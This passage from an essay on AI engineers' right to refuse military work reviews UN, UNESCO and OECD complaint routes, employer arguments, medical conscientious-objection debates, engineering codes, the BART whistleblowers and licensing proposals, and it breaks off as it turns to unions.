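The committee also borrowed from UNESCO's 2017 Recommendation, which has its own critics. Beiter (2019), in *Where Have All the Scientific and Academic Freedoms Gone?*, called it "only an imperfect blueprint" for interpreting the right to science, because it fails to deal with threats such as the pressure on universities to behave like businesses. On that view, the Recommendation protects researchers too little from commercial interests.

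### Complaints against a state

An engineer in Germany or France who has lost in the national courts has a year to complain to the Covenant committee under the Optional Protocol. The complaint is against the state, for failing to protect the engineer, and the company is not a party. If the committee agrees, it publishes its views and may recommend compensation or a change in the law. The state must reply in writing within six months, but nobody can force it to follow the recommendations.

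UNESCO has had its own complaints procedure since 1978. The Permanent Delegation of Denmark to UNESCO describes it as a way for member states to deal with individual complaints about human rights in UNESCO's fields, including the rights to free expression and to a share in scientific progress. Victims can file complaints, as can other people or organisations with reliable knowledge of a violation. A complaint must allege a breach of a human right, so citing paragraph 16 of the Recommendation would not be enough.

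A committee of state representatives examines the complaint behind closed doors, hears the government concerned and looks for a friendly settlement. It cannot award damages or give orders to an employer. The procedure suits a scientist whom a government has jailed or banned from travelling, because the government can end the problem by reversing its decision. It is poorly suited to a dispute over a work assignment, and once the United States has left UNESCO, it will presumably be of no use against the American government.

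### Complaints against a company

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, contain the best answer to a company's objection that it never agreed to anything. Under them, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the state they operate in does so. These rights include at least those in the Covenant, so an American company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the Senate never approved the treaty.

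The principles are also soft law, and no tribunal hears complaints under them. They provide that companies should set up their own grievance procedures for people they may harm, including employees, but the outcome depends on the company. Google and Microsoft have both published human rights policies that commit them to the principles, so an engineer at either can at least cite the employer's own policy. Anyone can also send information to the UN's independent human rights experts, who may write to a company and later publish the letter with any reply.

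The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have a complaints procedure. Each government that adheres to them must maintain a national contact point to handle complaints about companies. These governments include the United States, Britain, Germany and France, but not China. Individuals, unions and campaign groups can complain. The contact point decides whether the case merits attention, offers to mediate, and publishes a statement at the end. Some contact points say whether the company fell short of the guidelines, but the American one does not. No contact point can order a company to reinstate anyone, and a company can refuse to take part.

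Under the guidelines, companies should not punish workers who raise concerns in good faith. This helps an engineer who reports a project more than one who refuses to work on it, because the guidelines contain no right to refuse. An engineer punished for complaining about the targeting contract would have a reasonable case, but one punished for declining the assignment would have to argue that declining was a way of raising a concern.

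In 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software to Bahrain. The contact point could not confirm the sale, but it criticised the company for having no adequate human rights policy or due diligence. The complainants were campaigners, not Gamma's employees, and the company faced no penalty beyond the publicity.

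No AI company employee is widely known to have used any of these routes to defend a refusal, although UNESCO's procedure is confidential, so a case there would not be public. When whistleblowers at OpenAI objected to the company's confidentiality agreements in 2024, they complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can impose fines.

### Soft law in court

Judges sometimes use soft law to decide what a binding but vague rule means. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven most of the Central European University out of Budapest. The court cited a 1997 UNESCO recommendation on university teachers to explain what academic freedom means in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2016 that the views of a UN treaty committee carry considerable weight, although they do not bind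 German courts.

Those cases concerned what states may do. In 2021 a district court in The Hague went further and applied soft law to a private company. Dutch law requires companies to take proper care not to harm others, and the judges relied on the UN Guiding Principles to work out what that meant for Shell. They ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court cancelled the order in 2024 but agreed that Shell had a duty of care to limit its emissions.

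A dismissed engineer could try something similar. If the judge had to decide whether the employer's instruction was reasonable, the engineer's lawyer could cite paragraph 16 and General Comment 25 as evidence that many states and a UN committee think a researcher should be free to leave such a project. The employer's lawyer would reply that the same states called the right "recommended" and allowed employers to make exceptions. The judge could give the texts some weight, but only because national law had left the question open.

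The texts are harder to enforce in Britain and the United States, where many AI staff work. British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, which it has not done with the Covenant. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2021. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that the Universal Declaration does not by itself create legal obligations. It also held that Americans could not sue under a human rights treaty that the Senate had approved only on the understanding that courts would not enforce it directly. The Senate has not approved the Covenant.

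## The case that employers and governments should decide

A legislature could settle the doubts about soft law by giving employees an enforceable right to leave projects for reasons of conscience. Opponents of such a right hold that the engineer who objects to the targeting model should be free to argue, ask for a transfer or resign, but should have no protected right to refuse the work and keep the job.

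Supporters of this view argue that the employer owns the project and answers for it, so the employer should choose who works on it. Elected governments decide how to defend a country. Staff took the job freely and may leave. If they refuse, the work will go to less careful people or to rival states. Nobody could run a company if each employee chose their work by conscience. Few company leaders or officials have directly discussed a legal right to refuse, but they have made most of these arguments in related disputes.

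### What company leaders and officials have argued

In October 2018, Microsoft was bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract that some of its staff opposed. That month its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology. He accepted that AI raises new ethical questions about weapons, but said that the executive, Congress and the courts control the American military. He argued that a company that left the market would have less influence over how they answered those questions. According to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections Microsoft confirm they will provide the US military*, Smith also said that military AI mattered to everybody, "not just young people who happen to live on the West Coast".

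Smith paired this with an offer to staff. He did not expect everyone to agree with the company, and he noted that some employees were citizens of other countries and might not want to work on certain projects. Anyone who wanted to change project or team, "for whatever reason", could look for another opening with help from human resources. This falls short of a right, because the employee has to find a vacancy and Smith did not say what would happen if there was none. It is more generous than the 2017 Recommendation in one respect, because the employee does not have to give a reason.

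By 2026 the dispute was about who sets the limits on military use of AI. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said in January that the Pentagon would reject AI models that would not let it fight wars. A Pentagon memo that month gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an account by a former research scientist there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held out for guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On 27 February President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*).

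Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'* reports that Altman cited the recent American actions in Iran and Venezuela as examples and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that."

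Altman was talking about what a supplier may tell its customer. An engineer who declines to work on a model is not telling the Pentagon how to use it, so Altman's remarks support a ban on refusing only if refusing to work on a model amounts to deciding how the Pentagon uses it.

### Leaving a project and stopping it

If a scientist's refusal could stop the work, the scientist would in effect be deciding whether it went ahead. In *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court warned of chaos if one researcher's conscience could determine whether a drug project continued. But the UNESCO and UN texts only let a researcher leave, so the company can still keep the contract, put someone else on the project and deliver the model.

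The difference shrinks when the person is hard to replace. Turner hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to resign over a classified Pentagon contract, and thought his departure could leave the Gemini models "in shambles". Dean stayed and Google signed. If several ordinary engineers left a small company's only project together, they might stop it without meaning to. A defender of the right can say that finding willing staff is a normal business risk, like finding staff at the wage on offer. An employer can reply that when the wage is the problem, it can at least raise it.

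The employer is legally responsible for the project, since it signed the contract and pays if delivery fails. But an example from two of the firmest opponents of conscientious objection in medicine suggests that this does not relieve the engineer of moral responsibility. Savulescu and Schuklenk's *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying* (2016) describes a firing squad of ten who all hit the prisoner's heart at the same instant. It argues that none of them is only a tenth responsible, and that a member who believes the prisoner is innocent should put down the rifle, even knowing that the other nine will fire.

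### Whether elected governments have already decided

Savulescu and Schuklenk nevertheless think that doctors should comply with laws they consider wrong. They believe, for example, that couples should not be able to destroy spare embryos that others could use, and they want the law changed. Until it changes, they argue, fertility specialists who share this view should carry out couples' wishes. By the same reasoning, the engineer should vote and campaign against AI targeting while continuing to build it.

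The comparison has one important weakness. Savulescu and Schuklenk rely on patients' legal right to a treatment that only doctors can provide, and an army has no comparable right to a particular engineer's work. Many democracies that conscript soldiers exempt conscientious objectors, so an elected government's decision to fight does not normally determine who must take part.

The democratic argument is also weaker for foreign staff. Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Voting in Italy would have given her no say over either government. Smith partly concedes this point in the remark about employees from other countries.

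Even for citizens, a use can be lawful because no legislature has considered it. Turner objected to "any lawful use" partly because surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind. If a parliament had debated AI targeting and approved it under stated conditions, an engineer would have less reason to say the public had not decided.

Governments may also know too little about what they buy. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argued that agencies are generally unqualified to assess the models and assumptions in the systems they deploy, which puts a burden on the people who build them. He cited two researchers who sent 42 open records requests about predictive software to public bodies in 23 American states. Only one body could explain which algorithms its software used and how the developers had made the software. This evidence is old and comes from civilian agencies,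 and the Pentagon has far more technical staff. The evidence also supports a duty to inform the customer more than a right to leave.

### "Someone else will do it"

Events in 2026 gave this argument considerable support. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks while it was still fighting Anthropic in court, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google could therefore say it was hardly alone. A Google spokeswoman said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. If the Pentagon could do without a leading AI developer, one engineer's refusal would presumably not stop its work.

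*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes for a Cambridge course, gives several replies. Few people have advanced mathematical skills, and a new team may struggle to take over technical work if nobody from the old one will explain it. Delay can be as good as prevention, because a target may lose its value or a legal loophole may close. The employer also assumes that the task will certainly get done, but can honestly say only that someone else might do it.

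How much this helps the engineer depends on the job. Very few people can design the training of a leading model, but many more can adapt a finished model to recognise vehicles. Chiodo's example of a difficult handover is a codebase without comments, but AI coding tools can now often explain such code. A former Google employee told Fortune magazine that companies think AI may even replace engineers.

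A more serious worry is that if the people most troubled by civilian deaths all leave the targeting project, those who take over may test it less thoroughly. But forcing the objectors to stay may not produce careful work either. Savulescu and Schuklenk accept that unwilling doctors might do the job half-heartedly, but say no data from Sweden or Finland, where doctors have no right to object, suggest that this happens. A lack of data is not strong evidence, though. An engineer who can change projects also has less reason to resign, and can still raise concerns inside the company.

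Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the argument about rival states, saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replied that a company can accept this and still refuse particular uses, for instance by supplying missile defence but not autonomous targeting. Opponents of a right to refuse add that engineers in Beijing are unlikely to use such a right even if they have it on paper, so any delay caused by refusals would fall mainly on democracies. The delay would be small if employers could quickly replace the engineers who refused.

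### "You knew the job"

Savulescu argues in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that people who will not provide legal and beneficial care because it conflicts with their values "should not be doctors". In a later article, he and Schuklenk propose writing the job's requirements into the contract and selecting candidates who accept them. An AI company could do the same. Someone who joins a company that makes targeting software, under a contract that describes the work, has a weak claim to refuse it.

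Many AI staff made no such choice. Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids. Google then had a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped in February 2025. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven in 2018, told Fortune that Google's AI staff were "not people who are necessarily expecting" to work for a defence contractor. With a general-purpose model, almost any job can become military work even if the employee's role stays the same.

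Savulescu and Schuklenk answer that what a doctor expected on joining should not decide policy, because a medical career may last forty years and the profession changes in that time. They leave open whether existing doctors might keep an exemption that new ones would not get. In their argument, however, society changes what the job involves, whereas Google changed its principles on its own.

*Conscientious objection to abortion*, an article on South Korea, defends allowing doctors to object when their legal obligations change abruptly, because they then remain accountable for their own practice instead of blindly following policy. For AI companies, the natural compromise would be to protect people hired before the employer changed its policy on military work, and let the company set clear terms for everyone hired afterwards.

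Some employees can also leave more easily than others. A well-known researcher can find a new job in days. An engineer in the United States on an employer-sponsored visa may have only sixty days after quitting to find a new sponsor, and a data labeller may have no savings.

### Conditions borrowed from medicine

Philosophers of medicine have debated these questions in more detail than anyone in computing. *Do not harm*, a recent defence of objection by doctors, describes two extreme positions, that doctors may always refuse and that they may almost never refuse. Most writers seem to favour a compromise that lets doctors refuse under certain conditions. Even Savulescu would tolerate objection if enough other doctors were willing and able to provide the treatment, according to *In the Literature* (2013).

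Mark Wicclair, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, defends a limited right to refuse. In his 2019 slides, *Reasonable Accommodation*, he criticised a US health department rule for showing little concern for patients. The department thought rights of conscience were worth protecting even if they reduced access to care. Wicclair thinks objectors should give advance notice where they can and avoid delaying a patient's care or overburdening colleagues or employers. He would also reject objections based on prejudice or plainly false medical beliefs.

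The usual conditions for refusing work are notice, sincerity, a substitute and no serious harm to third parties. All of them can be applied to AI work, but some need changing.

A notice requirement would oblige the engineer to object by the time the company assigns the work, not in the week before delivery. But staff may not know about a contract in time to object. Google never announced its classified contract internally, according to Turner, who learned of it from a group chat. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that managers had urged staff to trust the company's leadership. A fair rule would therefore also require the company to tell staff about military contracts, as far as secrecy laws allow.

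Sincerity is hard to judge because an employee might invoke conscience to escape a dull project. *Conscience at the End of Life* puts the burden of justification on the medical objector, partly because a doctor has more power than a patient. That reason does not apply to an engineer, who has less power than the company. The company could reasonably require the engineer to explain the objection and correct any mistake of fact, such as believing that a model selects targets when it only schedules repairs. A company that follows Microsoft's approach and accepts any reason does not need to judge sincerity.

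A company could staff its defence projects with volunteers in place of employees who object. *Conscientious objection to intentional killing* defends a legal right for health workers to refuse to take part in what they plausibly see as intentional killing. Under its proposal, colleagues who cover for them should be spared other unattractive tasks in return. Patients may face delays or extra travel, but they should not lose access to a legal service. Targeting is the AI work closest to this case, although an engineer adapting a model is many steps further from a death than a doctor giving an injection.

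The third parties are harder to identify. They include soldiers who might depend on the system and civilians it might endanger. If software protecting troops from incoming missiles had a defect, an engineer who knew how to repair it should probably do so before leaving, just as a doctor should treat an emergency. A safety tester might have to hand over unfinished findings. But the condition would be useless to objectors if an employer could treat every commercial deadline as an emergency.

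Savulescu and Schuklenk think this kind of compromise fails by the objector's own moral standards. A doctor who believes abortion is murder cannot consistently send the patient to a colleague who will perform it. Similarly, an engineer who briefs a replacement on the targeting model is still helping to build it. For objectors who find even a short handover intolerable, a conditional right offers little more than the freedom to resign.

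### What refusal costs and what it changes

Opponents of a right to refuse sometimes argue both that refusing is pointless and that it would make companies unmanageable. Each claim may be true of some staff, but it is hard for both to be true of the same engineer. Excusing an engineer who is easy to replace causes the company little disruption, while a refusal by the only person who can do the work may well affect what the company builds.

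The burden of an exemption depends partly on the size of the company. Smith said that Microsoft often had open jobs because it was large and had many products. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2023, American employers who refuse to accommodate a worker's religious practice have had to show that accommodating it would substantially burden the business. Disputes over that rule should give some idea of how much exemptions burden employers, though swapping a Sunday shift is easier than replacing a specialist.

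Staff protests have had mixed effects. Google gave up Project Maven after staff protested in 2018, but it signed the classified contract in 2026 despite an open letter from hundreds of employees. The 2018 protest still had some effect years later. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven.

Those employees were trying to change the company's decision. Someone who withdraws quietly, gives notice and helps a replacement settle in puts much less pressure on the employer, so the conditions that make a refusal easy to accommodate also make it unlikely to change what the company builds. Withdrawing quietly may be enough for an engineer who only wants to avoid working on the targeting project, but one who wants to stop it would need the support of colleagues.

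## The case for binding professional codes

A surgeon who refuses to operate without the patient's consent can tell the hospital that the operation would break the profession's rules and that they could lose their medical licence, so they don't need to appeal to conscience. Supporters of professional codes want engineers to be in the same position. They argue that a right to refuse is strongest when refusing is also a duty, owed to a profession that can discipline its members.

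Such a duty would weaken several of employers' arguments against a right based on conscience. The engineer with the targeting assignment would not have to prove that the objection was sincere, because the rule would apply whatever the engineer believed. The company would have known the rule when it hired its staff. It would also struggle to replace the engineer, since anyone else from the same profession would owe the same duty.

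In return, the engineer could refuse only what the profession had agreed to condemn. A code that prohibits unsafe targeting systems would not protect someone who refuses because they think all AI targeting is wrong. The argument also holds only if existing codes require refusal and the bodies that issue them have some power over the people who build AI.

### What five codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, has the most demanding code of the five. It requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. They must not complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of applicable engineering standards. If the employer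 insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

This duty resembles the right to withdraw in the UNESCO and UN texts, but it depends on technical standards. The targeting engineer would have to withdraw if the company insisted on delivering a model that failed the applicable standards. If the model met them, a moral objection to its purpose would not count under this clause. Standards for AI are also still new and mostly voluntary. The code leaves open whether "the public" includes civilians in another country. Only one of its two main confidentiality clauses makes an exception for disclosures that the code authorises, so an employer could dispute the engineer's freedom to report. Engineers who are unsure how the code applies can consult NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, although its opinions are not legal advice.

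The Association of German Engineers (VDI) comes closer to accepting refusal on moral grounds. Under its 2021 *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs*, engineers who cannot settle a moral conflict with their employer should seek institutional support and, as a last resort, consider going public or even refusing to continue. An earlier VDI text listed the same two options for emergencies but did not call them a last resort, a phrase UNESCO dropped in 2017.

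VDI also prohibits developing products that have only immoral uses, which an international ban might indicate. Since nearly every model is dual use, this excludes very little AI. Other clauses are more useful to the targeting engineer. Engineers should ensure that people can always trace the decisions of AI systems and find them plausible, and responsibility must ultimately rest with humans. Engineers must also not permit dangers that are, or appear to be, uncontrollable. Read literally, that would stop a lot of work on the most capable models, but the principles do not specify who judges whether a danger is uncontrollable.

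The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a worldwide body with many members in computing. Under its code, members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. The code has no clause on refusing work.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computing professionals, adopted its present code in June 2018. The code makes a person's own ethical judgement "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment" (ACM, 2018). The sentence ends a principle about competence, so an employer could argue that it concerns only whether the person has the skills. But under the same principle, professionals should assess the "advisability" of an assignment as well as its feasibility, which supports the broader reading.

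The ACM code does not prohibit work on weapons. It requires those responsible for a system intended to do harm to make sure the harm is ethically justified. Someone who believes that lawful targeting is justified can therefore build a model for it without breaking the code, and a colleague who disagrees can decline. The ACM also accepts that it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders ignore a risk, but warns that misguided reporting can cause harm.

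An older code for software engineers is stricter with managers. The IEEE Computer Society and the ACM published it jointly in 1999, and it is still online as the Society's *Code of Ethics*. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe and does not diminish quality of life. Managers should not ask engineers to do anything inconsistent with the code, or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Engineers should also make sure that employers know of their commitment to the code, which gives employers some notice of a possible refusal.

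| Code | If an employer insists on harmful work | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Demands withdrawal if plans break engineering standards | Members | None in the code, but a state board can revoke a licence under its own rules |
| VDI | Permits refusal as a last resort | Nobody formally; it offers engineers guidance | None |
| IEEE | Silent on refusal; demands disclosure of dangers | Members | Censure, suspension or expulsion |
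| ACM, 2018 | Permits refusal | Members, though the ACM offers it as guidance to all computing professionals | From a letter of admonishment to expulsion |
| IEEE Computer Society and ACM, 1999 | Demands that engineers withhold approval from unsafe software; no clause on leaving a project | In its own terms, anyone who claims to be a software engineer | None |

The penalties in the two computing societies affect only membership and its benefits. The bylaws of IEEE (2022) require the votes of two-thirds of the directors present to impose a sanction. The ACM can also bar a member from its conferences and journals, which would hurt an academic but hardly affect an engineer whose company publishes little. The ACM may decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute or if the matter is already in court, as would be the case in many disputes between an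 engineer and an employer.

The IEEE's use of these powers can seem to have little to do with harmful products. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023), for example, announced a five-year suspension under the clause on harassment. Neither society is widely known to have expelled anyone for building a harmful system on an employer's orders, though the ACM keeps its proceedings largely confidential. For an engineer who has to choose between breaking the code and losing a salary, the society's threat is much weaker than the employer's.

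### The BART engineers

A profession could also defend members whose employers punish them for following its code. The best-known test came in California in 1972, when Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was about to open a computer-controlled railway around San Francisco. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, doubted that the control system was safe. When their managers did not act, they took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang later described this as a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and thought the worst thing Helix could do was to go public.

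Helix raised the matter at a board meeting without naming his sources. The board sided with management by ten votes to two, according to the Online Ethics Center, though it notes that another source gives the vote as eight to two. Managers then identified the three engineers and told them to resign or be fired. They refused to resign, and BART dismissed them in early March without written reasons. According to Hjortsvang, the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

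Bruder was a licensed engineer, and shortly before the board met he had called the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers to ask for support. The society's local chapter took up the case and petitioned the state legislature, whose analyst later reported serious problems at BART. In October 1972, weeks after the railway opened, a train failed to stop at the end of the line in Fremont and derailed, injuring several people.

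None of this got the engineers their jobs back. *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* reports signs that BART's managers obstructed their search for new ones. The engineers sued for wrongful dismissal about a year later. The IEEE filed a brief in support, arguing that an engineer's contract includes an implied term that the engineer will protect public safety, so an employer that dismisses someone for doing so breaks the contract. The three engineers settled out of court in 1975, reportedly for $75,000 in total, and no judge ruled on the argument. Engineers have since made similar arguments. *Judges Versus Engineers* describes the case of Monts, an engineer without a written contract who argued that engineers have an ethical obligation to speak out. American courts differ on whether a professional code counts as public policy.

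Roy Anderson (1974), an officer of the local chapter, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* whether engineering societies as they then stood could protect members who put public safety first, and thought that "the answer probably is no". He had taken part in the campaign, so he was hardly neutral, but he also knew how little the chapter had been able to do. The society could embarrass BART and lobby politicians, but it could not stop a dismissal, because BART didn't need its approval to hire or fire anyone.

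According to ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics and Gaps Therein*, a critical presentation by an IEEE member, the IEEE gave major support in three such disputes before 2005. These were the BART case and those of Virginia Edgerton, who had warned of a fault in New York's police dispatch computers, and Salvador Castro, who had found a defect in a medical device. In all three, the employer had already dismissed the engineer when the IEEE stepped in. The presentation also criticizes the board for later restricting this kind of help.

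The IEEE bylaws still allow the board to support engineers and scientists whose livelihood is at risk because they followed the code, for example by publishing the board's findings. But the IEEE ethics hotline does not accept reports about members' employers, and its guidance is that members who want help should seek their own counsel or consult the employer. The two rules are compatible because requests for support go to a separate committee, but an engineer who tried the hotline first might never learn that the committee could help.

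All three BART engineers were reporting a danger, and none had refused an assignment. Their technical case was strong, and the Fremont accident soon made it stronger. An engineer who objects to a targeting model that works as intended would be asking a professional society to take sides on a moral and political question on which its members probably disagree.

### Why the codes reach few AI engineers

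Nobody has to join the ACM or the IEEE to work on AI. IEEE members agree to follow its code when they join, as IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies* explains, but they can end that commitment by leaving. Chiodo's course notes give actuaries as a contrasting example. Actuaries formed a profession almost two centuries ago, and their professional bodies license them, require continuing training and enforce a code. Chiodo argues that a code for mathematicians could not yet be enforced in this way. It would also be unclear whom it covered, since many mathematics graduates call themselves software engineers or analysts. A code for AI staff would have the same problem, because they come from mathematics, physics and several other subjects.

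In the United States, the stronger form of control is the state licence. Every state requires engineers who offer their services to the public to have one, and state boards can revoke it for misconduct. Most states, however, exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. The usual justification for this industry exemption is that the company is legally liable for what it sells, so the public does not have to rely on an individual engineer's signature. By common estimates, about four in five American engineers work without a licence.

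Legislatures can narrow the licensing exemption. In September 2018, gas explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. Federal investigators found that no licensed engineer had reviewed the gas company's plans, and by the end of the year the state had passed a law requiring a licensed engineer to approve such work.

Removing the exemption would still not be enough for software, which state boards hardly regulate. Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998, and ten licensing boards later supported a national exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the American licensing exams, first offered the software exam in 2013. When NCEES announced that the exam would end after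 April 2019, it reported a total of 81 candidates over five sittings.

These numbers are weak evidence of what software engineers think about licensing, because almost none of them needed a licence to work. When NSPE (2018) asked about the decision, Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, said it was hard to get people to take the exam if the boards were not regulating the profession. In April 2017 the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering.

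### Canada and the title "software engineer"

In Canada, provincial laws let the engineering profession regulate itself, and generally only licensed people may call themselves engineers. The regulators can also discipline members for failing to act. In Ontario, an engineer who does not correct or report a situation that they believe may endanger the public commits professional misconduct and can lose their licence. Ontario's industry exemption is narrower than most American ones and mainly concerns the machinery that a company uses to make its products.

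Alberta became the test of whether this system could reach software companies. In 2022 Canada's engineering regulators declared jointly that nobody could use the title "software engineer" without a licence. Alberta's regulator asked a court to stop Jobber, a software company in Edmonton, from giving the title to unlicensed staff. Technology executives complained to the premier, Danielle Smith, that the rule made it harder to compete for workers, because companies elsewhere used the title freely. In November 2023 the court rejected the regulator's application. It found that Jobber's staff were not practising engineering, and it saw no danger to the public that would justify an order. Before the end of the year, the province changed the law to let people use the title without a licence.

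The regulator was trying to protect a title, so a victory would have changed little about how people build software. Jobber could have renamed its engineers "developers", and the profession's duties would still not have applied to them. To bind AI staff, a province would have to treat building certain AI systems as the practice of engineering and require a licence for the work itself. The executives' complaint about competing for workers would then carry more weight, because a company could not avoid the rule by changing job titles.

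### The chemists' guidelines

Scientists in industry have one international code written partly for them, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, though it covers only chemistry. Germany proposed the guidelines, and chemists from more than twenty countries took part in two drafting meetings in The Hague in March and September 2015. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, hosted the meetings. The guidelines are a short list of principles that national societies, universities and companies can build into their own codes. In 2016 the American Chemical Society brought together chemists from several countries to write a global code that drew on the guidelines.

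The guidelines address "chemistry practitioners", including those who work in industry. Practitioners should protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and diversion, and report any misuse to the relevant authorities. Supervisors are also responsible for ensuring that their staff do not use chemicals for harmful purposes. The guidelines have no clause on refusing work and no penalties, so on paper they do less for a conscientious employee than the ACM code does.

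The guidelines get their strength from the Chemical Weapons Convention, an earlier treaty that has been in force since 1997. All but four of the world's states have joined it, and each member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to develop or produce chemical weapons. A chemist who refuses an employer's request for a nerve agent is therefore refusing to commit a crime and hardly needs a code to justify it. The chemist also has somewhere to report the request, because every member state must have a national authority for the treaty, and the OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants.

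The convention also covers dual-use chemicals. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chemists can thus tell forbidden work from ordinary work even when both involve the same substance.

An AI code modelled on the Hague guidelines would have no such treaty behind it. No treaty bans the use of AI to select military targets, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it excludes systems that serve only military purposes. An engineer in Europe whose employer asked for a prohibited scoring system would be in a similar position to the chemist. An engineer asked to build a military targeting system would have no such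 prohibition to rely on, and a code could provide one only if the profession condemned work that governments allow and often pay for.

### Licensing AI engineers

Some recent proposals would make AI engineering a licensed or registered profession. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has proposed that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and should set technical standards together and police themselves. This is partly meant to move control over the design of AI systems from companies to engineers. In Britain, the professional body BCS has called for people in high-stakes computing jobs, including AI, to be registered professionals who meet independent ethical standards. Sam Altman's suggestion to the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful AI would instead regulate companies, and would give individual engineers no duty to refuse work.

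Others would start with weaker measures. Dent recommended that AI researchers keep in mind the spirit of the doctors' Hippocratic Oath, but did not say who would enforce it. Oaths have a poor record in technical fields. According to Chiodo, a scholar proposed one in 2002 for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, and by 2009 only 75 researchers had signed it. Chiodo would rather have professional societies investigate complaints of unethical work and publish the results. Their findings would have no legal force but could damage a reputation, and this system would cost far less to set up than a licence.

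The ACM itself opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The objection is stronger for AI, where an exam on technical methods could be out of date within a year. But a licence could also test professional conduct, on which most American states require new lawyers to pass a separate exam. An AI licence could concentrate on testing, disclosure and when to refuse work.

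It is also hard to decide who would need the licence. If everyone who contributes to a model needed one, the rule would cover thousands of people, including data labellers, and would shut out many who learned the work without a degree. A lighter system would license only the person who approves a model's release, much as a licensed engineer seals the plans for a bridge. That person could block a release by refusing to sign, but the company would choose who held the post. The engineer several levels below who adapts the model for targeting would have no licence, and so no professional duty to cite when refusing.

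National licences also apply only within the country that issues them. A company could move the work to an office in a country that doesn't require them, and a company that operated only in such a country would have an advantage. Chemical companies have much less to gain from moving weapons work abroad, because nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A binding code may work against opponents of military AI. The members of a profession, or their elected officers, decide what its code contains, and many engineers regard defence work as honourable. NSPE members must already act for each employer as "faithful agents or trustees". A licensing board could use a clause like that to discipline an engineer who abandoned a lawful defence project without notice or disclosed its details to the press. Such a decision would matter more if the board had stronger powers.

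Medicine has professional duties that bind every doctor and, in many countries, a separate right for individual doctors to object. AI engineers could probably agree on a duty not to release a targeting system unless it has been adequately tested and requires a human decision before each strike. They are unlikely to agree that nobody should build one, so an engineer who holds that view would still need a right of conscience, or colleagues willing to bargain with the employer for one.

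## The case for winning the right through unions

Supporters of the union approach argue that a right to refuse does little unless colleagues can enforce it. An engineer who refuses alone to work on a targeting system, and gets a poor review six months later, has to find a lawyer and argue about the manager's motives. A union can send someone to the disciplinary meeting, pay for the lawyer, notice when the same thing happens to several people and, as a last resort, call a strike.

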